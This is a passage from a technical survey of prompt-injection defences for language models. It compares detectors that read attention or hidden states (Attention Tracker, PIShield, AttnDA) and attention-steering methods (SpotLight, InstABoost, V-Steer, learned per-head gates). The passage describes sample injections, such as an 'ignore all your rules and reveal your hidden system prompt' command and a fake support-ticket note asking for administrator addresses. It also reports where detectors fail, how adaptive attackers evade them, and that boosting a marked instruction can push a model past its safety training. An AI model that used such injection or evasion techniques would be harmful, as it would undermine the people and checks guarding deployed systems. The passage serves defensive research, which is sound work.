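In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI made the broadest comparison of internal signals, testing five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

| Method | What it reads | What its developers or testers fitted it to |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield | The vector at the last input token | Clean and injected inputs |
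| J-Lens | Words that match the model's internal vectors | Clean and injected inputs |
| Attention Tracker | Attention in Hung and colleagues' important heads | Heads that lose attention to the instruction under simple attacks |
| Role score | Systemness of the untrusted text | Text inside different role tags |
| Exposure probe | The vector just before the reply | Tool results with and without an injection |

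The role score adapts Ye and colleagues' method, which used Userness for injections. J-Lens is based on an Anthropic tool for finding concepts that a model represents but may not write down. In this comparison, J-Lens also used vectors from the reply, while the other methods used only the input.

In every input, the system prompt told the model only to be a helpful assistant, and the user's message contained a task, then a label, then the external content. The trusted instruction was therefore the task in the user's message. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. Two runs of a GPT-5.6 model judged whether each attack had succeeded, with a further check when they disagreed or were unsure. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

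The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing attacks from the harmless inputs, first for successful attacks only, then for failed attacks only, then for all attacks together.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Qwen, all | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
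| Role score | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.519 | 0.788 | 0.711 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.980 | 0.935 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role score detected successful attacks better than failed ones on both models. PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better. All ten differences are larger than their margins of error.

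The overall scores hide this pattern. Attention Tracker and PIShield score almost the same on Qwen (0.794 and 0.793), although Attention Tracker is much better at detecting successful attacks and PIShield is much better at detecting failed ones. The overall score is an average weighted by how many attacks succeed, so Attention Tracker's would have been about 0.72 if only 10% of the Qwen attacks had succeeded and about 0.92 if 90% had.

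Gupta and Tembey suggest that some methods detect whether the model has recognised an attack, while others detect whether the attack is influencing the reply. An obvious attack may be easy both to recognise and to refuse. For example, one failed attack on Qwen told the model to ignore all its rules and reveal its hidden system prompt. A successful one was written as an internal note in a support ticket and asked for administrator addresses instead of a summary.

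This explanation fits PIShield, J-Lens and Attention Tracker well, but it fits the exposure probe less well. Like PIShield's, the probe's training labels recorded whether an injection was present, yet it detected successful attacks better. Both methods also read the model's state at or near the end of the input, so neither the labels nor the point of measurement can explain the whole pattern.

The selection of attacks may explain part of it. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that had succeeded. These versions added a line telling the model to treat the injected instruction as authoritative. The stronger versions account for 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma (41%), but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen (7%). A method that responds only to the added line would therefore appear to detect success on Gemma. The exposure probe's advantage on successful attacks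 is 0.24 on Gemma but 0.06 on Qwen, which is the pattern this problem would produce. Attention Tracker's advantage is about 0.25 on both, so the replacements probably don't explain its result.

Other differences in wording, length or attack type could still affect every method. The experiment also used only one prompt format, with an unusually clear boundary between the task and the external content, and two models of similar size. The results are good evidence that detecting an injection and detecting its influence are different tasks, but they don't establish a general ranking of the five methods.

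### Rival accounts or successive steps

Role confusion could cause attention loss. If an injected command has vectors like those of real user instructions, its keys will be similar too, and heads that normally attend to the user's instructions may give it a high score. The user's actual task would then receive less attention.

Attention could also contribute to the mistake itself. A token gets information about its tags only through attention, and in a long web page, an injected command may be thousands of tokens away from the marker that identifies the page as tool output. The command might therefore attend only weakly to its tags, letting its style determine its role, and the last input token might then attend strongly to the command. This sequence would fit the results so far, but none of them tests all of it.

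Gupta and Tembey found that both the Attention Tracker score and the role score were higher for successful attacks. Role confusion and the shift in attention could be causally linked, or the attack text could affect each separately. Some attacks, such as Ben-Tov and colleagues' unintelligible jailbreak suffixes, don't sound like a user or a system prompt and seem to work without role confusion.

Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often wrote that a tool result looked suspicious and then failed to resist it. This is harder to reconcile with the strongest version of role confusion, in which the model cannot distinguish text that sounds like a user from text that comes from one. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which the command's tokens may resemble a user's message while the tokens just before the reply carry information that something is wrong. Ye and colleagues' measurements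 are also compatible with such a mixture. In 100 attacks that combined a command with invented reasoning, the commands had an average Userness of 51.1% and an average Toolness of 32.5%.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to change role and attention independently while keeping the text the same. They could change the role by adding a vector that makes the command's tokens look more like tool output to the model. They could change attention by recording the attention weights from one run and imposing them on another. The table shows what should happen to a successful injection under three explanations.

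| Intervention | Role acts through attention | Only attention matters | Role acts by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the command towards the tool role and let attention change | Attention to the command falls, and the attack fails | Attack still succeeds unless attention also changes | Attack fails even if attention stays the same |
| Shift the command towards the tool role but keep the original attention weights | Attack still succeeds | Attack still succeeds | Attack fails |
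| Keep the command's role but impose the weights from a run in which the model resisted | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack still succeeds |

The intervention in the second row is the most informative because it removes the only path by which role could affect attention. The attack might also succeed less often without failing completely. Researchers would need to add random vectors of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance might interrupt an attack. Early informal attempts to change a command's role in this way have had mixed effects on attack success, and the effect may depend on how researchers construct the vector.

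## Attention as an attack detector

The attention shift can help detect attacks, whether or not it causes the model to obey them, as long as it occurs in most attacks and rarely occurs otherwise. Hung and colleagues used the shift to build a detector called Attention Tracker. It was almost perfect on short texts but much less reliable in later tests with optimised attacks and tool outputs.

### From focus score to alarm

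Attention Tracker must first select the important heads. After that, it can compute the focus score for any input during a single forward pass, the computation the model performs anyway before it writes the first word of a reply. It rejects the input if the score is below a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a user asks for a summary of a recipe page. The clean page has a focus score of 0.8, so the model summarizes it. The same page with a hidden instruction to tell a joke scores 0.3, so the detector flags it as an attack.

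The check adds only a few milliseconds of running time in tests by Kawasaki and Lee, but it can use a lot of memory. The standard way to obtain attention weights is to store the weight from each token to every other token, for every head. At 2,048 tokens, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. The number of stored weights grows with the square of the input's length, so an input four times as long has sixteen times as many. Attention Tracker uses only the weights from the last token, and Kawasaki and Lee suggest that storing only those would avoid much of the extra memory use.

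The detector also needs access to the model's attention weights. A company that uses a closed model cannot read them, although Hung and colleagues point out that the model's developer could supply the focus score. The company could instead run the same input through an open-weight model and measure that model's attention, but this requires an extra forward pass, and the two models may respond differently to an attack.

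Someone also has to choose the threshold. A high threshold catches more attacks but raises the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that set off an alarm. A low threshold raises the false-negative rate, the share of attacked inputs that pass unnoticed. A common approach is to set the threshold on clean examples. For a detector other than Attention Tracker, *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 benign inputs and sets the threshold so that at most 1% raise an alarm. That limit allows one false alarm in the sample, which is so small that the true rate could easily be 2% or 3%.

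### Near-perfect results on short texts

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on two public datasets, using the same five open-weight models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) as in their earlier measurements. Both are single-turn datasets, meaning each input has one instruction and one piece of text, with no tools or earlier messages. Open-Prompt-Injection combines ordinary language tasks, such as grammar correction and spam detection, and inserts the instruction for one task into the data for another. The other dataset, from the company deepset, has a test set of 116 inputs.

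The paper compares Attention Tracker with four other detectors. Prompt Guard, from Meta, and a detector from the company Protect AI are small classifiers trained on many examples of injections. The known-answer method asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under test, and treats the text as an attack if the word doesn't appear in the reply. The fourth method asks a model whether the text is safe. The table gives each detector's AUROC, or the range across the five models if the result depends on the model.

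| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Known-answer method | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |
| Asking a model | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |

Each of the other detectors did poorly on at least one dataset or model, while Attention Tracker never scored below 0.97. It used heads selected on thirty random sentences and one simple attack, without any examples from the two datasets. Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads would work across datasets and kinds of attack.

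Kawasaki and Lee later repeated the deepset test on the same models with corrected code and got an average AUROC of 0.97, so the result on short texts is reliable. But the only metric in the original experiments was AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, and the tests didn't include tool outputs or injections optimised by an algorithm.

### Optimised attacks and other detectors

Google DeepMind tested Attention Tracker on two kinds of optimised attack in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). One, Beam Search, adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make it more likely to succeed. The other, Actor Critic, has a language model rewrite the injection repeatedly, guided by how close each version comes to succeeding. The researchers measured attention in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, rather than in Gemini itself.

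The methods tested for comparison were a classifier based on ShieldGemma, a Google model for flagging unsafe content, and self-reflection, in which a language model judges whether something is wrong. Each false-positive rate in the table is the highest rate for any single benign item.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Beam Search attacks detected | Actor Critic attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
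| Attention Tracker, lower threshold | 1.4% | 66% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker, higher threshold | 10% | 87% | 69% |
| Self-reflection | 1.4% | 88% | 65% |
| ShieldGemma classifier | 0% | 91% | 82% |

At a false-positive rate of 1.4%, Attention Tracker missed every Actor Critic attack, while self-reflection caught 65% of them. Attention Tracker could match self-reflection only at about seven times the false-positive rate. The ShieldGemma classifier beat both on every measure.

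The jump from 0% to 69% between the two thresholds shows that most Actor Critic attacks had focus scores in a narrow range. They lowered attention to the instruction more than most benign inputs did, but no more than some. One possible reason is that a language model wrote the attacks, so they may read more like normal text than random tokens do.

The change of model may also have made Attention Tracker look worse. The paper is about attacks on Gemini, and an injection that diverts Gemini might not divert Gemma's attention as strongly. Attention Tracker also detects successful injections better than failed ones, so it would probably miss more of the attacks that had no effect on Gemma.

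### Error rates behind a high AUROC

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that AUROC alone is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use. They measured the error rates of Attention Tracker and Prompt Guard on Open-Prompt-Injection, with 700 clean inputs, and on a new benchmark, MMLU-PI, with 200 clean inputs from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The attack combined several handwritten tricks, including a false claim that the original task was complete and an order to ignore earlier instructions.

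| Detector | Benchmark | AUROC | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Open-Prompt-Injection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

On MMLU-PI, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 1.00 but missed 69% of the attacks. This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if clean inputs have focus scores of 0.8 to 0.9 and attacked inputs have scores of 0.3 to 0.7, every attacked input scores lower than every clean one, so the AUROC is 1. But a threshold of 0.5 would miss the attacks that score between 0.5 and 0.7, while a threshold of 0.75 would catch every attack.

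Prompt Guard missed no attacks, but it also flagged 89% of the clean inputs in Open-Prompt-Injection.

Attention Tracker's result on MMLU-PI shows that a threshold that works perfectly on one kind of text can fail on another. A better threshold would have fixed the result, so the failure doesn't show that attention carried too little information. Operators would need clean and attacked inputs from their own application to find the right threshold, which weakens the claim that the method needs no data of its own. Jia and colleagues also found that attackers who know how the detector works can evade it.

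### The cost of false alarms when attacks are rare

Benchmarks often contain at least as many attacks as clean inputs. In ordinary use, attacks are likely to be much rarer, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, 10 of which contain injections, and Attention Tracker has the detection rates that Google DeepMind measured for Beam Search attacks. At the lower threshold, it detects about 7 of the 10 injections and raises about 140 false alarms, so roughly 1 alarm in 22 is real. At the higher threshold, it detects about 9 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 1 alarm in 116 is real. AUROC would be the same even if 5,000 of the emails contained injections.

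The problem is worse for software agents, because a single task can involve many tool outputs. If an agent reads 20 clean outputs and each has an independent 1.4% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 25%. If each has a 10% chance, that rises to 88%, and an agent that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish the task.

Jia and colleagues note that frequent false alarms frustrate users and create work for the people who must investigate them, until the operator abandons the detector. An overwhelming number of false positives also hindered Google's 2026 search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month.

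### Tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee ran what they describe as the first evaluation of Attention Tracker in a realistic agent setting. They used the same five models as the original study and added AgentDojo and two other datasets.

InjecAgent covers agents that use many different tools, and it supplied 992 attacked inputs but only 16 clean ones. LLMail-Inject comes from a competition to attack an email assistant. It contains only attacks, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini to remove the injection from each of 272 emails and produce a clean version.

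They first selected the important heads on synthetic sentences, as in the original method, and then again using training examples from the dataset under test. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models.

| Test data | Heads selected on synthetic sentences | Heads selected on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 |
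| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 |

When attention heads were selected using the synthetic sentences, detection on AgentDojo was close to chance. Qwen2 scored 0.39, which is worse than chance, because attacked inputs tended to have higher focus scores than clean ones. Better training data solved the problem on InjecAgent but hardly helped on AgentDojo.

The LLMail-Inject result may overstate how well the detector works. Each clean email is the attacked email with some text removed, so it is nearly always shorter. Some attacked emails were almost entirely injection, and GPT-4o mini was allowed to return only a word or two of these. A score that falls as the data gets longer could therefore distinguish many attacked emails from their clean versions without responding to instructions.

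### How long tool outputs affect the score

Llama 3 8B's clean and attacked AgentDojo scores overlap. This seems to contradict the length test by Hung and colleagues, in which longer data barely lowered the same model's focus score.

Both findings could be correct, because length can matter little in short inputs and a great deal in long ones. The released code computes a ratio, dividing attention to the instruction by total attention to the instruction and data. To illustrate this ratio with invented figures, suppose the user's task contributes 100 to a head's softmax total, an injection also contributes 100, and each ordinary data token contributes 0.1.

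| Length of ordinary data | Ratio for clean inputs | Ratio for attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 tokens | 0.91 to 0.77 | 0.48 to 0.43 |
| 1,000 to 3,000 tokens | 0.50 to 0.25 | 0.33 to 0.20 |

The length triples in both rows. In short inputs, this changes the ratio much less than an injection does, and a threshold of 0.5 separates clean from attacked inputs perfectly. In long inputs, the ordinary text contributes as much as the task or more, so the clean and attacked ranges overlap and no single threshold separates them. A clean output of 3,000 tokens has the same ratio, 0.25, as an attacked one with 2,000 tokens of ordinary data. The released detector flags ratios of 0.5 or lower, so it would flag every input in the second row.

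The content of tool outputs, as well as their length, probably makes detection harder. A tool output such as a list of bank transactions often contains the answer to the user's question, so a head may attend to it even when it contains no attack. The datasets Kawasaki and Lee compared differ in both length and composition. Padding deepset's short texts to the length of a tool output would help separate the two explanations.

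### Weighting each head separately

Attention Tracker gives every important head the same weight and ignores all the others. Kawasaki and Lee replaced this average with a classifier called AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each its own weight. Apart from a small correction that keeps the weights stable, the weight is

weight = (attacked mean − clean mean) / (attacked variance + clean variance)

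The means and variances are those of the head's ratio in the training examples. The classifier multiplies each head's ratio by the head's weight and sums the results. A high total indicates an attack. A head affects the total more if its ratio changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise.

Suppose one head's ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.50 under attack and another's rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and every variance is 0.01. The first head's weight is −0.30 / 0.02 = −15, and the second's is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. A typical clean input scores −15 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.30 = −10.5, and a typical attacked input scores −15 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = −5.5. The second head contributes to the difference, but Attention Tracker would have to ignore it because its ratio rises.

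Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on the model's hidden state, the final layer's vector at the last input token. The next table gives average AUROCs on AgentDojo for all three methods, by training data.

| Training data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA | Hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 | not reported |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
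| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

AttnDA scored 0.94 with training examples from AgentDojo, so attention does contain information about these attacks, but a plain average over a few heads loses it. With any other training data, AttnDA scored only 0.62 to 0.65. The hidden-state classifier had the same weakness, which suggests that poor transfer between kinds of input is not specific to attention.

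Attention Tracker did better than AttnDA on deepset and LLMail-Inject when both methods were trained on the dataset under test. But when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75.

The weights in Qwen2 help explain why the AgentDojo training data made such a difference. Under attack, the ratio rises in 41.7% of heads on AgentDojo but falls in nearly every head on deepset and LLMail-Inject. An injection adds text to the data, which should lower the ratio, so length alone can't easily explain the increases unless the clean tool outputs happened to be longer than the attacked ones.

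Kawasaki and Lee also compared the full sets of weights from different training datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity between the weights from AgentDojo and those from the other datasets was only 0.06 to 0.17, compared with 0.26 to 0.65 among the other datasets. The heads that reveal an attack in a tool output therefore seem largely different from those that reveal one in a short text.

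A more complex classifier did not solve the problem. When the researchers let the classifier account for how heads within a layer vary together, its AUROC for Qwen2 on AgentDojo rose from 0.88 to 0.98. But the same classifier scored 0.31 on LLMail-Inject and 0.26 on InjecAgent, far worse than guessing. It had evidently learned details of AgentDojo that were misleading elsewhere.

### A sample of 51 inputs

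All the AgentDojo results depend on 51 inputs, 25 from its banking tasks and 26 from its tasks in Slack, the workplace chat program. The researchers had too little GPU memory to run the rest of the benchmark. They also divided these inputs between training and testing, so each test used fewer than 51. If a test set contains ten attacks, each attack determines a tenth of the AUROC.

Selecting new heads on AgentDojo had erratic effects across models. It raised Attention Tracker's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.78 for Phi-3 but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.53 for Gemma 2. More relevant training data should not normally lower AUROC that much, so the average increase from 0.57 to 0.62 is too small to interpret.

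The evidence for AttnDA's advantage is stronger on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee repeatedly resampled the test inputs and found a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for the average AUROC of AttnDA classifiers trained on AgentDojo, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. This interval reflects uncertainty from the small test set but not from the small training set. When they tested the same classifiers on the other three datasets, the intervals included Attention Tracker's averages, so AttnDA's advantage there could be due to chance.

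The figure of 41.7% is also uncertain because many of Qwen2's heads lacked a stable direction. The researchers didn't analyse the weights of any other model. They advise anyone who uses these detectors with agents to include examples from agents in the training data, but their experiments don't show how many examples would be enough.

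## Raising attention to trusted instructions

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use attention steering, which changes the model's attention during the computation to give the trusted instruction more influence while the model still processes the rest of the input. A detector, by contrast, can only flag or reject an input. The methods in this section need someone to mark the trusted text in advance, whereas attention sharpening and suffix suppression, which researchers tried on jailbreaks, act on whichever tokens have the largest scores or weights.

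### Four ways to raise the share

The four main methods all change how a head divides its attention between the marked instruction and everything else. In the formulas below, p is the instruction's share before the change.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, proposed the simplest method, InstABoost. It adds a constant B to the score of every instruction token, in every head of every layer, before the softmax. This multiplies the instruction's part of the softmax total by e^B, so

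new share = p·e^B / (p·e^B + 1 − p)

Suppose the instruction tokens hold 10% of a head's attention and B is ln 4, or about 1.39. Their weight before normalization grows from 0.1 to 0.4, while the other text's weight stays at 0.9. The instructions' share rises to 0.4 / 1.3, or about 31%, and the other text's share falls from 90% to 69%.

PASTA, a method from 2023, instead lowers the score of every token outside the instruction by adding ln α, with α between 0 and 1, in a chosen set of heads. Within one head, α = 1/4 has the same effect as B = ln 4. The usual setting, α = 0.01, is far stronger and would raise the instruction's share of attention from 10% to 92%. To choose the heads, a developer steers them one at a time on example tasks and keeps the ones that help, which often takes thousands of runs for each model and task.

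Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, wanted to avoid this search. Their method, SpotLight, sets a target share T and changes every head in which p is below T. It adds ln(T/p) to the instruction's scores before the softmax, which gives

new share = T / (1 + T − p)

SpotLight's formula always leaves the instruction's share of attention a little below the target, although other papers describe the method as enforcing a minimum share. With a target of 30% and a starting share of 10%, the instruction gets 25%. The formula sets the bias to ln 3, about 1.10, but reaching 30% would require a bias of about 1.35.

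Split-softmax, which Li and colleagues designed to counter instruction drift, raises the instruction's share of attention after the softmax. If the instruction's attention weights add up to p, the method rescales them to add up to p^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and rescales all other weights to add up to 1 − p^k. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. Li and colleagues reported that the method compared favourably with two strong baselines.

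The table applies the four formulas to three heads that start with different shares. The settings are illustrative and give similar results at 10%.

| Method | Setting | Heads changed | Start at 1% | Start at 10% | Start at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax | k = 0.5 | all | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| PASTA | α = 1/4 | selected | 4% | 31% | 73% |
| SpotLight | T = 30% | those below T | 23% | 25% | 40% |
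| InstABoost | B = ln 4 | all | 4% | 31% | 73% |

The methods differ most in heads that barely attend to the instruction. InstABoost leaves such a head almost unchanged, while SpotLight raises its attention to the instruction from 1% to 23%. The increase could do harm if the head serves another function, such as processing the user's question. Guardieiro and colleagues argue that a constant bias makes head selection unnecessary, because heads that attend little to the instruction barely change.

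### SpotLight on seven models

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 10% throughout. On IFEval, they marked the instructions in the user's message, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. SpotLight raised the average share of prompts in which a model followed every instruction from 43% to 51%, and each model gained between 5 and 11 points. PASTA, with 75 steered heads per model, averaged 44%.

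The SpotLight paper also introduces a test of instruction drift, in which the user gives five instructions at the start and then makes five requests. Accuracy fell by 18.2% on average over the five turns without SpotLight, and by 9.3% with it.

On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two of ten paragraphs, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of exact answers rose from 54% to 59%. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers marked the two facts that supported the answer, and a real system would not have them marked in advance.

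Another experiment marked text in a system prompt that listed forbidden topics and told the model to respond to questions about them with "I cannot answer". SpotLight increased the use of this exact reply to harmful requests by 9.7% on average, and by 28.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment also included harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to "kidnap" an audience's attention. With SpotLight, the models answered about 2% more of these on average, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered slightly fewer. PASTA oversteered badly in this test, causing two models to refuse every harmless question.

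Raising the target made SpotLight oversteer too. Models refused more harmful requests but also many more harmless ones, and an extreme target made their text incoherent.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried rescaling the weights after the softmax, which performed much worse at high targets. The timing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because multiplying the weights and then making them add up to 1 again is mathematically the same as adding a bias to the scores. One possible reason is that rescaling reaches the full target, while SpotLight falls well short of a high one. For example, if the instruction starts with 5% of the attention and the target is 50%, SpotLight raises its share to only 34%.

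Running times rose by between 3% and 33%, depending on the model and the dataset.

### InstABoost on fifteen tasks

Guardieiro and colleagues compared InstABoost with PASTA and SpotLight on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B. In each task, a short instruction came before the user's question, such as to answer with sadness or adopt a persona. They tuned the strength of InstABoost and SpotLight for each task on separate examples. The table gives the average success rate in per cent for each type of task.

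| Type of task | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Question answering | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Toxicity | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Jailbreak | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |

Steering clearly helped with emotion. On question answering and toxicity, no method beat simply writing the instruction, and the differences were within the margins of error.

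InstABoost's largest gain was on the jailbreak tasks, which also shows a risk of the method. Llama 3 scored 0.6% on these tasks without any instruction, so a success must mean that the model answered a harmful request. With InstABoost, it did so in 59% of cases. The method strengthens whatever instruction someone marks, including one that tells the model to ignore its safety training.

The researchers also had a language model rate each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance to the question. SpotLight's relevance scores dropped steeply as they raised its target. In one example, the instruction was to express sadness and the user asked for a definition of art. With a target of 40%, the model wrote only about feeling sad and scored 0 for relevance. InstABoost's relevance score stayed at 2 even when it multiplied the instruction's part of the softmax total by 19, though its fluency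 score fell to 1, from 2 at a mild setting.

Each team found that its own method worked best, and tested SpotLight with settings it chose. But they agree that a high SpotLight target makes a model neglect the user's question.

Guardieiro and colleagues explain this trade-off with a simplified model in which each piece of the prompt acts as an if-then rule. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step, a bias of B means that an attack needs

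(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

times as much influence as before to override the instruction. With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and B = ln 4, the factor is 1.3. But the competing rules also include the facts the model needs for its answer, and these lose weight at the same rate. On a small network that learned to solve logic puzzles, a bias of 2.5 meant that attacks needed more repetitions to succeed, while accuracy on clean puzzles fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Real prompts contain far less tidy rules, so the factor is best read as an illustration.

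### A bias that grows with the conversation

The decay law suggests that the bias should grow with the context. Xiang tested this by taking the bias that had offset the dilution, ln((q + 1) / P) at position q for a prompt of P tokens, and multiplying it by a strength s. For a 20-token prompt and s = 0.5, the bias doubles the prompt's contribution to the softmax sum at about token 80 and multiplies it by ten at about token 2,000.

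Only one of Xiang's experiments used an instruction. The system prompt told chat versions of Qwen2.5 to answer only in French, and the models wrote 2,048 tokens. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the proportion of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% at s = 0.5. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the strength.

Xiang found that s = 0.5 raised perplexity by only 2.6% on Pythia-160m, but the benefit was measured on a different model.

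The larger Qwen model also began to echo the instruction. The proportion of outputs that mentioned answering in French in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The forced length is partly responsible, since much of this text was filler the model wrote after its story ended.

A constant bias with the same average strength produced just as much French, with less echoing. Xiang then ran eight-turn conversations in which the user wrote in English and the replies could end naturally. Without a bias, the replies stayed in French throughout 25 of 32 conversations. The growing bias raised this to 27 at the lower strength and 29 at the higher one, and the matching constant biases gave 27 and 28. Differences of one to four conversations could easily be chance. Xiang concludes that the extra attention helps and that how it changes over time doesn't matter.

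These results are further evidence that attention to a system prompt affects whether a model follows it. They don't show that lost attention caused the original failures, because boosting attention could also compensate for some other weakness.

### Editing values to enforce the hierarchy

None of the four basic methods deals directly with two instructions that conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces V-Steer, which raises the influence of one instruction and lowers that of the other. It changes the value vectors and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A model stores a key and a value for each token as it processes a prompt, and V-Steer edits the stored values once, before the reply begins.

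The method first estimates how much the system instruction and a conflicting, lower-priority instruction each contribute, through each attention head, to the reply's most likely first token. In every head where the lower-priority instruction contributes more, it multiplies the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting instruction by 0.25. Suppose a head gives 10% of its attention to the system instruction, 60% to the user's conflicting instruction and 30% to other text. After the edit, the three contribute as if their weights were 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30. The other text's contribution stays the same, whereas changing the weights would also have altered it through the softmax.

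Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using Control Illusion, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user's message make incompatible demands, such as answering in English and answering in French. The models followed the system prompt in fewer than 18% of cases without steering and in 70% to 92% with V-Steer. They did so in at most 32% of cases when the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" was added to the system prompt instead.

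The study also tested PASTA's reweighting on the same benchmark, without PASTA's search for heads. The reweighting scored 58% to 79%, below V-Steer in every setting. It also made text generation 2.4 times slower, because optimised attention software never stores the attention weights that PASTA needs to change. V-Steer slowed generation by about 1%.

On IHEval, a broader benchmark with conflicts between system, user, history and tool messages, V-Steer raised the overall score from 11.4 to 38.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 42.8 to 63.8 for Qwen2.5 32B. When combined with a prompt that stated which messages take priority, it slightly outperformed HieraCRO, a training-based method, on three of four models.

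Both benchmarks contain fixed conflicts written without V-Steer in mind, so the reported results don't measure how well the method would resist an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might look for wording that affects the model before the edit, or from outside the text that V-Steer weakens.

### Learning a gate for each head

Shilov and colleagues did test against attackers who adapt. Their October 2026 method, Heads of Security, learns how much each head should attend to text from each source. It puts every token in one of three channels. The trusted channel holds the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own text. The untrusted channel holds tool outputs, and the third holds the template tokens. Each head then adds

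ln σ(g)

to a token's score, where σ(g) is a learned number between 0 and 1. The value of g depends on the head, on the channel of the token that is reading and on the channel of the token it reads. If a head splits its attention equally between the user's request and an injection, a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text changes the split to 91% and 9%.

Training changes only these gates, which total 46,080 parameters in Llama 3.3 70B and 18,432 in gpt-oss-20b. It uses the same data and objective as SecAlign, which changes many more parameters.

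The first adaptive attack, RL-Hammer, used a language model trained to rewrite injections until they succeeded. The table shows the best attacker's success rate against each version, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |

The gates look much stronger here, but a better method of training the attacker could raise the attack's success rate. An attacker trained against the gated gpt-oss model succeeded so rarely that it had little to learn from, and it ended up weaker than one trained against SecAlign.

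The second attack, Claudini, had full access to the model. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol improve the attack over 50 rounds to defeat the gates. Claudini then optimised a 120-token suffix for each example. It still broke half the examples, but needed about three times as much computation to do so as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign.

Against fixed attacks on AgentDojo, the gates reduced Llama 3.3 70B's rate of successful injections from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 53.7% to 58.5%. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, successful injections fell from 18.5% to 1.4%, but completed tasks also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%. SecAlign raised completed tasks on AgentDyn to 41.7%, with a 5.4% rate of successful injections.

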